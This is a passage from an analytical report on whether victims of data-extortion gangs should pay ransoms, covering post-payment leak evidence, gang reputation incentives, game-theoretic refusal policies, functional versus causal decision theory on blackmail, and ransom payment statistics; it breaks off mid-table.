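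The agency's statement doesn't give the number of paying victims whose data the agency found. According to Krebs on Security, an agency official said that LockBit never deleted data after receiving a ransom. Either way, LockBit had broken its promise to at least some of the victims who paid.

Although their files were kept, many of these victims may have avoided publication until the raid, and anyone counting leaks would have counted their payments as successes. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that many lawyers and incident responders had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its word. They had judged the group by the leaks they could see.

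### Payments with no known leak

In March 2025, hackers stole data from Berkeley Research Group, a California consulting firm that works on the bankruptcy cases of Catholic dioceses. The data included information about survivors of clergy abuse. The firm paid a ransom and received a "destruction log" and a promise that the thieves would not disclose anything. That May, its lawyers wrote to the US government that experts monitoring the internet had found no sign that the thieves had broken their promise (Payne, 2025, *Consulting firm says it paid hackers ransom to delete data*).

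Few records are more harmful to expose, so the firm had an unusually strong reason to pay. But its lawyers wrote less than three months after the breach. At that stage, PowerSchool's payment would also have looked successful, because its schools didn't receive demands until about five months after the theft.

Another payment became public through a leaked negotiation chat. In May 2025 Kairos, a data extortion group, demanded $3 million from an American local government that described itself as "a small county with limited resources". The county offered $100,000, then raised its offer to $255,000 and $430,000. Kairos lowered its demand to $2 million and finally set a deadline for $1 million. The county paid that amount in Bitcoin on 13 June, according to *U.S. Government Agency Paid $1M to Data Extortion Group Kairos* (Paganini, 2026).

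In return, Kairos sent a 238-megabyte text file listing the names of the files it claimed to have deleted. Anyone with a copy of the data could have produced the same list, so it shows only that Kairos once had the files, which the county already knew.

No leak of the county's files is publicly known, but the payment didn't keep the affair private. The names of sample files in the chat suggest the victim was Union County, Ohio, which had told 45,487 people that criminals had stolen data including fingerprints and passport details. *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion* (Popa, 2026) notes that neither the county nor Kairos has confirmed the link. Researchers also found a server, probably used by Kairos, displaying a seizure notice from Ukraine's security service. If the county's files were still on it, Ukrainian investigators may have them now.

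Instructure's agreement with ShinyHunters belongs in this group too, since no leak of the Canvas files was known months later.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Thieves can sell data privately, so the absence of a public leak doesn't mean that they kept their promise. Firms that monitor criminal forums see only the places they can get into.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the thieves kept a copy, and a 10% chance that a copy they kept comes to light within three months. After three quiet months, the chance that they kept one is

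(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) = 57%

so the silence has told the victim almost nothing. If a kept copy had a 50% chance of surfacing over several years, the same sum after those years would give 43%. Silence becomes more reassuring with time, but a company can't wait that long to decide whether to pay.

By contrast, press reports overrepresent failed payments. A failure tends to become public because someone receives a new demand or sees the files for sale, whereas a company whose payment worked rarely wants to announce it. PowerSchool acknowledged its payment only after the schools received their demands. Counting famous cases therefore can't give a failure rate.

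### How often paid-for data reappears

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from the insurer Resilience, which found that 30% to 40% of the stolen data in its claims eventually leaked when the client paid, compared with 40% to 50% when the client refused, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims*. On these figures, paying reduces the chance of a leak by 0 to 20 percentage points.

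The magazine does not report the number of claims or how Resilience detected leaks. The companies that paid probably also differed from those that refused. If companies pay mostly when their files are valuable to other criminals, and so more likely to leak whether or not they pay, the true benefit of paying is larger than the gap suggests. If they pay mostly groups with a good record of keeping data private, the true benefit is smaller.

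Meurs and colleagues found results much more favourable to payment. At least nine of their 119 paying victims (7.6%) faced another demand, usually because the attackers claimed that the first payment covered only some of the locked servers. One company paid €10,000 and then received a demand for about €1.3 million. But none of the nine victims was asked to pay again to keep the same stolen files private.

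The absence of recorded leaks among the 119 paying victims is limited evidence that paying keeps stolen data private, because the criminals in these older attacks had mostly locked files rather than stealing them. A common statistical rule is that if something never happens in *n* cases, its true rate is unlikely to exceed about 3 ÷ *n*. That gives a limit of 2.5% if all 119 victims had data stolen, but 10% if only 30 did. The records might also miss files leaked after the police had closed the case. The researchers say their figures for failed keys are probably underestimates because victims did not always report what happened later.

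The figure was far higher in a 2026 survey by the security company Proofpoint, which covered almost 1,000 security professionals in 12 markets. Of those whose organisations had paid, 37% reported another extortion attempt, according to TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back*. Only 2% had paid without regaining access to their files. The survey combines payments for decryption keys with payments for silence, so some of the repeat demands were probably about locked systems, like those in the Dutch researchers' study. It also relies on respondents' own accounts, and Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks.

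Coveware's figures show what victims believe but not whether they are right. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of its clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid, a record low. But a few law firms paid the group Silent Ransom very large sums to protect their clients' files, which helped push the average payment up 176% to about $1.9 million. The median was $150,000.

Coveware has written that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility", according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. But Veeam's publication accepts that payment may reduce the risk of release in the short or medium term, a view that fits the Resilience figures better.

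### Why a gang might keep its word

Criminals have a commercial reason to be honest with victims who pay. LockBit wrote in its ransom notes that if it failed to delete data, "nobody will pay us in the future". Meurs and colleagues describe a 2020 case in which a manufacturer paid €22,000 and received only one of the three keys it needed. It got the other two without paying more by pointing out how much the failure would damage the gang's reputation.

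Each victim may deal with a gang only once, but negotiators and incident-response firms see the same gangs repeatedly and can warn their clients about the ones that cheat, so a gang that breaks its promises risks losing future ransoms. Suppose a gang could make $1 million by selling files it had promised to delete, but would then lose $100,000 a month in ransoms for as long as it operated. If it has a 5% chance of closing in any month, it can expect to last about 20 months, so cheating would cost it $2 million. If the chance is 20%, it can expect to last only five months, and cheating would cost it $500,000. The first gang would make more money by keeping its promise, and the second by selling the files.

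A gang's concern for its reputation discourages cheating only when people would find out. A gang that publishes files on its own leak site after being paid shows future victims that it breaks its promises, but one that quietly keeps a copy, or sells it to a fraudster, may lose nothing. LockBit kept files that victims had paid it to delete, and went on using its reputation to collect ransoms until the police looked at its servers. A stable gang's concern for its reputation is therefore a fairly good reason to expect it not to publish the files, but a poor reason to believe that it has deleted them.

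### When a good name stops mattering

A gang that is about to close won't lose future ransoms by breaking its promise to a victim. BlackCat took $22 million from one victim, shut down and said it had a buyer for its software. Its members could then have started again under another name, without the bad reputation. A victim can't easily tell whether a gang is planning to close, and a very large ransom may itself lead it to close.

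Police raids can have the same effect. When officers seize a gang's servers, its affiliates may still have their own copies of the stolen data and no longer have a shared name to protect. Two leading groups collapsed in 2024, which broke up the market for affiliates and exposed many broken promises, according to Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025). Raids may still be worthwhile, but they can make earlier payments less likely to keep data private.

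Partners also fall out over money, as Notchy and BlackCat did. Communications of the ACM describes leaked chats from the ransomware group Black Basta. The leaker alleged that some members had collected ransoms without supplying working decryption tools. The risk to the group's reputation did not stop them from profiting this way.

Some attackers have no established reputation to protect. One-person and very small operations accounted for 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13% in the first. These attackers may misunderstand what they have taken or be unable to deliver what they promise. Umerley advises checking their samples and not overreacting to their deadlines.

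Other groups care about more than money. Allison Nixon, who had doubts about Instructure's shred logs, told Krebs on Security (2026) that Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters (SLSH) differs from older Russian gangs in ways that give reason not to trust it to destroy data. Its extortion quickly escalates to threats of violence against executives and their families. The group's name draws on LAPSUS$ and ShinyHunters, the names linked to the Mercor and Canvas extortions, but these labels are loose and don't prove that the same people were involved.

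Finally, a gang can intend to keep its promise and fail. The Icarus operator reportedly lost control of Klue's data by mistake. In 2020 a group that Coveware was negotiating with vanished for weeks and later said a virus had made its members ill. Coveware first thought this was an excuse, but now thinks they were probably early COVID-19 cases.

### What probability to use

Estimates of the chance that stolen data leaks after the victim pays range from a few percent to about 40%. The low end comes from older cases, in which criminals mostly sold decryption keys and police may not have heard about later leaks. The high end comes from an insurer's recent claims data and is probably the better starting point for a developer facing data extortion now.

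A developer could reasonably put the chance of a visible leak after payment below 30% if the gang is established and has a long record, only one known party holds the data, and the secrets will soon be out of date. It should probably go above 40% if the gang is new, its partners are quarrelling, or the records will stay sensitive for decades. These adjustments are guesses, because nobody has published leak rates for each type of gang. The chance that the thieves have kept a copy is higher than the chance of a visible leak, perhaps much higher.

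The decision should depend on how much difference paying makes. The Resilience figures suggest that data often stays off the internet even when a victim refuses to pay. For example, LockBit threatened to publish files from Fulton County, Georgia, in February 2024, then removed the listing when the deadline came. The county said nobody had paid. Experts told Krebs on Security that LockBit had probably lost the files in the police raid and was bluffing.

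For the invented company, which would lose $100 million if thieves published its files, the highest ransom worth paying changes as follows:

| Assumption | Chance of a leak after refusal | Chance of a leak after payment | Highest ransom worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 90% | 60% | $30 million |
| Resilience, widest gap | 50% | 30% | $20 million |
| Resilience, middle of each range | 45% | 35% | $10 million |
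| Resilience, no gap | 40% | 40% | nothing |

With the middle figures, paying the $10 million demand only breaks even, though it looked like a bargain before. The 90% in the first row may still be right for a group that routinely publishes the files of victims who refuse, so the thieves' record after refusals matters as much as their record after payments.

The $100 million should include only losses that keeping the data private would prevent. McGowan, writing for Resilience in *How ransomware groups are changing the game with double extortion*, points out that a company that pays still has to notify its customers and may still face regulators and lawsuits. If $40 million of the loss would arise anyway, the middle row supports a ransom of at most $6 million.

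## Whether a policy of refusal is rational

The calculations so far start after a theft, when it is too late to deter the thieves. A refusal policy adopted beforehand can leave a company worse off in each theft it suffers but better off overall by reducing the number of thefts. Whether it reduces them depends on what thieves expect the company to do when they demand payment. Economists study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices.

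### Solving the game backwards

In its simplest form, data extortion is a game with three moves. The thieves decide whether to attack, the victim decides whether to pay, and the thieves decide whether to publish. Each side can foresee what the other will do later, so game theorists solve the game from the last move to the first.

The invented company again stands to lose $100 million and faces a $10 million demand. The chance of publication is 90% if it refuses and 60% if it pays. In this example, an attack costs the thieves $100,000.

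The thieves move last, and publishing the files costs them almost nothing. If the company refuses to pay, publishing shows the next victim that they carry out their threats. Publishing after a payment would damage their reputation, though someone else with a copy may still leak the files. The company therefore expects to lose $90 million if it refuses and $70 million if it pays, so it pays. The thieves foresee this and attack, because they can spend $100,000 to earn $10 million.

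The company would do better if the thieves expected a refusal, since they would then have little reason to spend the $100,000. But announcing "we never pay" doesn't create that expectation, because the thieves know that once they have the company's files, paying will save it $20 million. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) solves a similar game for ransomware and concludes that victims who value their files above the ransom cannot credibly threaten to refuse.

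The German economist Reinhard Selten found the same weakness in a firm's threat to start a price war against any competitor that enters its markets. As the economics website Econlib explains, a competitor that looks ahead sees that a price war would cost the firm more than it gained and enters anyway, so the threat deters only competitors that don't think it through.

Governments that vow never to bargain over hostages have this problem too. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to not bargaining. In their game, the government chooses how much to spend on security, and terrorists then attack if they expect to gain. A government may sincerely promise not to negotiate and regret it when terrorists seize someone important enough. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, give two examples. The Reagan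 administration traded arms for American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom gunmen seized at Maalot in 1974.

According to Sandler and Arce, a no-negotiation pledge works in this model only under four conditions. The terrorists must believe the pledge and gain nothing unless the government gives in. The government must know beforehand what refusing will cost and spend enough on security to make attacks fail. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice.

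An AI developer would have particular trouble knowing the cost in advance. Its board may adopt a refusal policy with stolen source code in mind and first have to apply it to millions of private conversations. If publication would cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, and nothing else changed, refusing would cost $900 million on average and paying $610 million, so sticking to the policy would cost an extra $290 million on average.

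Security can discourage thieves as well. Cartwright and colleagues adapted the hostage game to ransomware, and in their version criminals stay away only if the chance that an attack fails is at least

ransom ÷ (ransom + cost of a failed attack)

If thieves expect a $10 million ransom and lose $100,000 on each failed attempt, 99% of attempts would have to fail to deter them. One analysis concluded that security was unlikely to be that good. But if thieves expected to collect only $100,000, a 50% failure rate would be enough. The same security is therefore a stronger deterrent when thieves expect a company to pay little or nothing.

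### Where the thieves' threat gets its force

Thieves also have to make a threat believable. In 1976 Selten modelled a kidnapper who demands a ransom and a family that makes an offer. Killing the hostage gains the kidnapper nothing, so a perfectly calculating one would accept any offer at all, and the family would offer almost nothing. Selten's solution was to suppose that the kidnapper might kill the hostage in anger if the offer was too low:

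chance of killing in anger = *t* × (1 − offer ÷ demand)

Here *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the kidnapper's temper. A full payment brings the chance down to zero. The police may also catch the kidnapper and return the ransom, with a probability *q*. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out the solution step by step. If the family would lose *W* by the hostage's death, the most that it will pay in full is

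*t* ÷ (1 + *t*) × *W* ÷ (1 − *q*)

For the invented company, *W* can stand for the $30 million of expected loss that payment removes. Suppose the thieves' temper is 0.5 and the police never catch them. The formula gives a third of $30 million, or $10 million, so the company pays a $10 million demand in full. If the thieves ask for $15 million, the company's cheapest response is to offer $7.5 million and accept a 25% chance that the thieves lose their temper. The thieves would then receive only about $5.6 million on average. If they ask for $30 million or more, the company offers nothing. They earn the most by asking for exactly $10 million.

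A gang profits from a reputation for being unreasonable. Cartwright and colleagues point out that it benefits from limiting its own options, for example by refusing all counter-offers. They add that it needs a reputation for treating paying victims fairly. If a victim has a one-third chance of losing its files even after paying, the most it will pay falls by a third. Publicity about broken promises should therefore lower ransoms, including for companies that still intend to pay.

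In Selten's game, better police work raises the ransom the company is willing to pay but leaves the thieves worse off. If the police caught the thieves and recovered the ransom a fifth of the time, the company would be willing to pay $12.5 million instead of $10 million, because it might get the money back. If capture was as bad for the thieves as losing $40 million, they would stop attacking once the chance of capture passed 25%.

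Data thieves probably make a more believable threat than Selten's kidnapper. Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* that a hostage-taker might shrink from killing even after an insulting offer, while a ransomware gang doesn't have that reason to hold back. A gang that accepts low offers will also receive only low offers. In their model, a moderately aggressive gang walks away from an offer of half its demand 50% of the time, and a more aggressive gang does so 75% of the time. Real gangs can be more flexible, as Kairos was when an American county answered its demand with a very low offer.

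### The rule for a policy

A company choosing a policy should compare its expected losses over a period, before it knows whether anyone will attack. Let *a* be the attack rate, *d* the chance of publication after an attack, *L* the loss from publication and *r* the ransom. The attack rate and the chance of publication depend on the policy, so each has two values:

expected loss from paying = a(pay) × [r + d(pay) × L]

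expected loss from refusing = a(refuse) × d(refuse) × L

Refusing is cheaper when the second sum is smaller. Rearranging gives

a(refuse) ÷ a(pay) < [r + d(pay) × L] ÷ [d(refuse) × L]

For the invented company the right-hand side is $70 million ÷ $90 million, or about 0.78. A refusal policy therefore wins if it cuts the company's attack rate by more than 22%, the same threshold as for a payment ban. The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

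| Assumption | Chance of publication if it refuses / pays | Ransom | Fall in attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented company | 90% / 60% | $10 million | more than 22% |
| Smaller ransom | 90% / 60% | $1 million | more than 32% |
| Larger ransom | 90% / 60% | $30 million | any fall |
| Resilience, widest gap | 50% / 30% | $10 million | more than 20% |
| Resilience, middle of each range | 45% / 35% | $10 million | any fall |
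| Resilience, no gap | 40% / 40% | $10 million | none; refusing wins unless attacks rise by 25% or more |

If Resilience's figures are about right, a refusal policy covers its cost at this price even if it deters little or no extortion. A policy of paying makes sense only if gangs nearly always publish after a refusal and usually keep quiet after a payment.

A policy of refusing small ransoms is harder to keep, because the company saves less by refusing. Thieves who know this can lower their demand when a company won't pay. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, a study of how each payment raises the risk for other firms, finds a similar problem with taxing ransoms, since criminals who plan ahead could respond to the tax in ways that make victims more willing to pay. Still, a gang that lowers its demand from $10 million to $1 million gives up 90% of its potential income from that victim.

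The rule leaves out harm to future victims. If the company counted $20 million of that harm as a cost of paying, any reduction in its attack rate from refusing would be enough reason to refuse.

Research on kidnapping suggests that a fall of the required size is possible. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated that concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. Undoing such an increase would reduce kidnappings by 39% to 47%. But terrorists can often tell which government they are dealing with and know its record, whereas many data thieves know much less about their victims.

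### When refusing doesn't reduce attacks

The policy rule fails if the attack rate doesn't respond to the policy, for example because thieves don't know the policy exists. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (Fang, Xu and Zhao, 2020) models a hacker who cannot see how much a particular victim values its files and sets the ransom from an estimate of what victims in general would lose.

Suppose 30% of victims would pay $10 million and the rest at most $2 million. Asking everyone for $2 million earns $2 million per victim. Asking everyone for $10 million earns an average of $3 million, so the thieves ask for $10 million and 70% of victims refuse. The thieves expected those refusals when they set the price, so one more victim who quietly refuses would not change their strategy.

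To deter attacks, a refusal policy must be public, or at least known to the brokers and affiliates who choose targets. If only the board knows about it, the company will be attacked as often as if it paid. Refusing then makes sense only if it is the better choice in a single theft considered on its own, and in that case the company hardly needs a policy.

Even a public policy does little if the attackers don't choose their victims. Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, compares ransomware gangs to people buying lottery tickets. They attack whoever is vulnerable, and continue as long as

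chance of payment × ransom > cost of an attack

Galinkin put the cost of an attack at $4,200 and the average payment at $170,404 to $312,493. At those figures, gangs would break even if only 2.5% to 4.6% of successfully attacked victims paid. Among Coveware's clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted, a record-low 15% paid, which is still more than three times the break-even rate.

The comparison is rough, because Galinkin estimated the cost of cheap, mass-market attacks that lock a company's files. A group like FulcrumSec, which says it spent more than two months inside Novo Nordisk's network, must have higher costs. But the LiteLLM attack that hit Mercor did work like a lottery. TeamPCP didn't choose who installed the software, so it could hardly have spared companies known to refuse payment.

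A public refusal policy might still help after a theft. Thieves who have broken into thousands of companies have to decide which ones are worth negotiating with, and a company known to refuse is less likely to pay. It may receive fewer demands, though the thieves already have its data.

They can then try to sell the data to someone else, which weakens the policy further. If *s* is the price they can get elsewhere, an attack is profitable when

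(chance of payment × ransom) + (chance of refusal × s) > cost of an attack

Cartwright and colleagues assumed that criminals gain nothing unless the victim pays. That assumption is sensible for locked files, which are worthless to most other people, but stolen data can have other buyers. TeamPCP wanted about $25,000 for Mistral's code. By Galinkin's cost estimate, one sale at that price would cover almost six attacks even if no victim paid a ransom.

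Some attackers want something other than money. Sandler and Arce note that fanatical groups may gain from a failed hostage-taking because it publicises their cause. The hackers who threatened Ashley Madison wanted the site closed, so a policy of never paying ransoms would not have deterred them.

For an AI developer, a refusal policy should work best against criminals who pick their targets carefully, know the developer's record and can't easily sell what they take. Being well known helps a large developer deter such criminals, but competitors and foreign governments may also want its secrets, which would make the policy less effective.

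### Bluffing and reputation

Both sides can bluff. The thieves may not have the files, or may have lost them, as LockBit probably had in Fulton County's case. They may also not intend to keep their side of the bargain. Fang and colleagues include "fake" extortionists in their model, who take the ransom and do nothing in return. Victims can't tell them from genuine ones, and Fang and colleagues found that fakes may be more common than expected because the fraud can be so profitable.

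A company can announce that it never pays while privately keeping the option open, and thieves will suspect this. If an attack costs them $100,000 and a ransom would bring in $10 million, attacking such a company is profitable on average when the chance that it is bluffing is above 1%. Uber paid hackers and disguised the payment, which gives thieves reason to think the chance is higher than that.

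The usual way to become believable is to refuse real demands. Cartwright and colleagues acknowledge that refusing can be credible for governments or firms that expect repeated attacks and want to deter them. Building that reputation costs money. Suppose the invented company has always paid and is attacked at a rate of 10% a year, so extortion costs it an average of $7 million a year. It now faces a demand and is considering refusing from now on. Refusing this demand would cost it $20 million more than paying. If its new reputation halves the attack rate, its average yearly loss falls to $4.5 million, and it recovers the $20 million in eight years. If the rate falls only to 7%, recovery takes nearly 29 years.

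A startup with enough cash for 18 months has little reason to make that investment, but a famous developer might. If its attack rate was 50% a year and refusing halved it, the company would save $12.5 million a year and recover the cost in less than two years. In this respect, large AI developers are more like governments than like most firms. They are also among the few companies whose refusals make international news.

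A reputation for refusing can deter thieves partly because nobody knows which attack will be the last. If everyone knew, the company would have no reason to protect its reputation during that attack and would pay. The thieves would foresee this, so refusing the second-to-last demand wouldn't deter them either, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier attack. Thieves also can't rule out that an executive is as firm as GMO's Kumagai. A more calculating executive can therefore benefit from behaving as Kumagai does, but one leaked payment would end the pretence.

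### When the threat has already arrived

Suppose a company adopted a refusal policy for good reasons and thieves attacked it anyway. Refusing now costs $20 million more than paying, and nobody will ever learn what the company chose, so its reputation isn't at stake. Should it still refuse?

Whether a policy of refusal is rational depends partly on what makes a choice rational. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose "the action with the best causal effect" (*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, 2023). Once an attack has happened, the company can no longer prevent it, and paying leads to a smaller loss than refusing, so a follower of causal decision theory pays.

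Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers who both worked at the research institute MIRI, proposed a rival decision theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a choice as the output of a decision procedure that other people may be able to predict. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) explains that an agent should choose the output with the best effects everywhere the procedure runs, including inside someone else's prediction.

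In their Mechanical Blackmail case, the theories disagree about whether a victim who has received a blackmail letter should pay. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1 million. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

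A follower of causal decision theory pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1 million. A follower of functional decision theory refuses. If the victim's decision procedure leads to refusal, the blackmailer will have predicted this and never started the program or sent the letter.

Both theories tell an agent to maximise expected value, written E(V), and they differ in what the agent imagines changing:

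causal: E(V | do(act = *a*), what the agent has seen)

functional: E(V | do(output of the procedure, given what the agent has seen = *a*))

The instruction "do" means setting one thing to a chosen value, recalculating whatever depends on it and leaving everything else alone. The causal version changes only the act, so the blackmailer's earlier prediction stays the same. The functional version changes the output, which also changes the prediction.

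This is not a general rule against paying blackmailers. Suppose the blackmailer predicts correctly only 99% of the time. People who would refuse then face the program in 1% of cases and lose $1 million each time, an average of $10,000. People who would pay face it in 99% of cases and lose $1,000 each time, an average of $990. Under the functional theory, the victim should now pay. Refusing does better only if the predictions are right more than about 99.9% of the time. This follows from the policy rule, whose bound is the ransom divided by the loss, here one in a thousand, if payment always works and refusal always leads to ruin.

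Ordinary data thieves guess whether a company will pay mostly from its revenue and insurance, so their guess depends very little on how its board reasons. A company that followed functional decision theory would therefore usually have no more reason to refuse an unexpected, secret demand than one that followed causal decision theory.

Followers of causal decision theory don't always give in to extortion. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares' cases, XOR Blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Evidential decision theory, which tells people to do whatever they would be happiest to learn they had done, leads her to pay, because paying is a sign that the house is sound. The causal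 and functional theories both lead her to refuse, because paying can't remove termites.

Companies can make the evidential mistake with leak statistics by paying because payers tend to do better. If payers do better only because they dealt with more reliable gangs, paying does not itself improve a company's outcome.

### Objections and replies

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theory's advice to refuse blackmail absurd. He imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him, and who can keep it secret by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that he will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. People who refuse may rarely be blackmailed, but this victim already has been, so for him, Schwarz writes, "Not being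 blackmailed isn't on the table".

In Schwarz's example, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, functional decision theory favours refusal only when refusers are about a million times less likely to receive the threat. Almost nobody who refuses would then be threatened, but because the predictor is fallible, somebody could be, and that person would accept ruin to save a dollar. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

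The two sides disagree about how to measure success. Schwarz compares people in the same situation, where the one who pays does better. Yudkowsky and Soares also count the situations that people avoid because of how they reason. Schwarz concedes that selfish followers of the functional theory often do better on average across a population. He denies that this is the right test, partly because the result depends on the environment, and followers would do worse if somebody set out to punish them for following the theory. William MacAskill, another philosopher critical of the theory, similarly argues that it may sometimes be best to be the kind of person who follows it, even though acting as it directs is not rational.

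One defender, commenting on Schwarz's post, argued that if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, a committed refuser could never receive a letter, and a theory can't be faulted for doing badly in an impossible case. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors, so the case is possible. Another defender argued that the person reading the letter might exist only inside the blackmailer's prediction, and should refuse so that the real person never receives a letter, but Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real.

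This last argument is stronger if the blackmailer predicts people by running detailed simulations of them. Someone reading the letter could then seriously doubt that they were the real person and not the simulation. If the simulated person cared what happened to the real one, even a follower of causal decision theory might refuse, because refusing inside the simulation would cause the blackmailer to give up.

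The functional theory also has a technical gap, because it requires an agent to imagine that a fixed mathematical procedure gave a different output from the one it gives. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to work out what else would change. Schwarz adds that in ordinary logic anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so without a special method the agent could reach any conclusion. The answer seems clear enough when a predictor copies the agent's reasoning, but when a criminal has only a vague impression of a company's character, it is hard to say whether the prediction depends on the company's procedure at all.

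Schwarz suggests that giving people different values is another way to make them resist blackmail. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to surrender will refuse under causal decision theory, and blackmailers who know this will stay away. Likewise, if a company's directors hate financing criminals or care about the next victim, they count the payment itself as a loss, so the company can refuse a secret demand without any new theory of rationality.

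### Binding oneself in advance

Before any theft, the decision theories largely agree about whether the company should bind itself to refuse. Thieves who learn that it can't pay may attack someone else, so causal decision theory favors binding the company if the attack rate would fall by enough, which for the invented company means more than 22%. If the rate fell from 10% to 5%, being bound would be worth up to $2.5 million a year. Functional decision theory gives the company the same reason to want thieves to be certain that it won't pay. After a theft, the theories can't disagree about what a bound company should do, because it can no longer choose to pay.

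The same is true of Mechanical Blackmail. A victim who followed causal decision theory and could bind herself before the blackmailer made a prediction would pay up to $1,000 to do so. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses binding oneself in advance for Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards people it expects to pass up some money. Spohn's advice applies even to people who don't know whether they will ever face the problem.

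The timing of a commitment to refuse matters. A victim who commits after the program has started loses $1 million. A company that adopts a refusal policy after a break-in can't undo the theft, though it may persuade the thieves that negotiating would waste their time. Thieves can commit themselves too, for instance by refusing counter-offers or setting files to publish automatically. If both sides commit without learning of the other's commitment in time, the files are published and the thieves get no money.

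A commitment to refuse must also be strong enough to hold when breaking it would save the company a lot of money. Game theorists call a promise a credible commitment when others believe it because breaking it would be costly or impossible. In the original example, breaking the promise saves the company $20 million, so a $50 million penalty would hold it to its word. In the $1 billion case, breaking it saves $290 million, so the same penalty would not be enough. Thieves who understood this would look for more damaging files.

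A more binding commitment solves that problem by preventing payment even when refusal does terrible harm, so the company has to account for those cases before it commits. If nine thefts in ten would cost it $100 million each and the tenth $1 billion, with the ransom and the chances of publication unchanged, the average loss is $190 million. Refusing is then the better policy only if it cuts the attack rate by more than about 27%.

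## Whether refusals and bans reduce attacks

Nobody has directly measured whether refusing to pay makes a company less likely to be attacked. The nearest evidence comes from global counts of ransoms and victims, and from two American states that stopped their public bodies from paying. Researchers have also studied kidnapping, where governments have debated the same question for decades.

### Counting payers and ransoms

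Coveware reported that 23% of its clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, including 19% of those who suffered data theft without encryption, according to Help Net Security. By the second quarter of 2026, the overall share had dropped to another record low, and the share for theft alone had dropped to 15%. Coveware's clients may pay less often than other victims because they have all called in a specialist firm, and Coveware is openly sceptical about paying for deletion. The figures also leave out victims who never contact Coveware, such as a small firm that pays within a day and tells nobody.

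Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, uses Bitcoin's public ledger to add up payments to addresses it has linked to ransomware groups. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), it put the total for 2025 at $820 million, 8% below the $892 million of 2024. But its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, which it raised as it identified more payments, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million. The first estimate for 2025 was about 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024, so gangs probably earned about the same in both years.

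Outsiders can hardly check these totals, because firms that trace ransoms often keep the addresses private. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), an academic study of ransom payments, notes that public collections of addresses are far smaller. An earlier study of one such collection found $101 million in payments across 87 ransomware families.

Chainalysis also estimates the share of victims who pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the estimates as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. Victims' willingness to pay probably didn't fall that fast. Chainalysis wrote only that the share had "potentially" reached a record low, and it linked the drop to a 50% rise in the number of victims that gangs claimed on their leak sites. Those sites omit most victims who pay early and include some false claims. Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted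 old victims or copied names from other groups' sites.

Suppose gangs attack 100 companies, of which 40 pay and 60 appear on leak sites. Dividing payments by listings gives 67%. If the gangs then add 40 recycled names, the same calculation gives 40%, even though the same 40 companies paid.

The newest victim counts have the same weakness. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* recorded 6,256 victims in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. GuidePoint Security found a similar 43% rise for the second quarter, but both firms relied on leak sites, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many attacks happened.

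The best official figures come from the United States and stop at 2024. Banks and other financial firms must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) counts 1,512 incidents and about $1.1 billion in payments in 2023, both records, and 1,476 incidents and $734 million in 2024. Payments fell by a third after police action against BlackCat and LockBit, while incidents fell by 2%.

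FinCEN learns of an incident mainly when somebody tries to pay, and only 176 of the 7,395 reports it used concerned victims who had not paid. Its figures therefore show nearly as many payers sending smaller sums, about $500,000 per incident instead of about $730,000. They don't measure how many victims refused, so they can't show that gangs attacked almost as often while losing a third of their income. They also include attempted payments.

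Surveys give a different picture again. Sophos found that 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid in its 2026 survey, about the average of the past four years. These victims could get a working key for their money, and they are not small firms, so the figure isn't comparable with Coveware's 15%. The typical payment varies even more, as Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026) and the other sources show:

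| Source | Whom it counts | Share who pay | Median payment |
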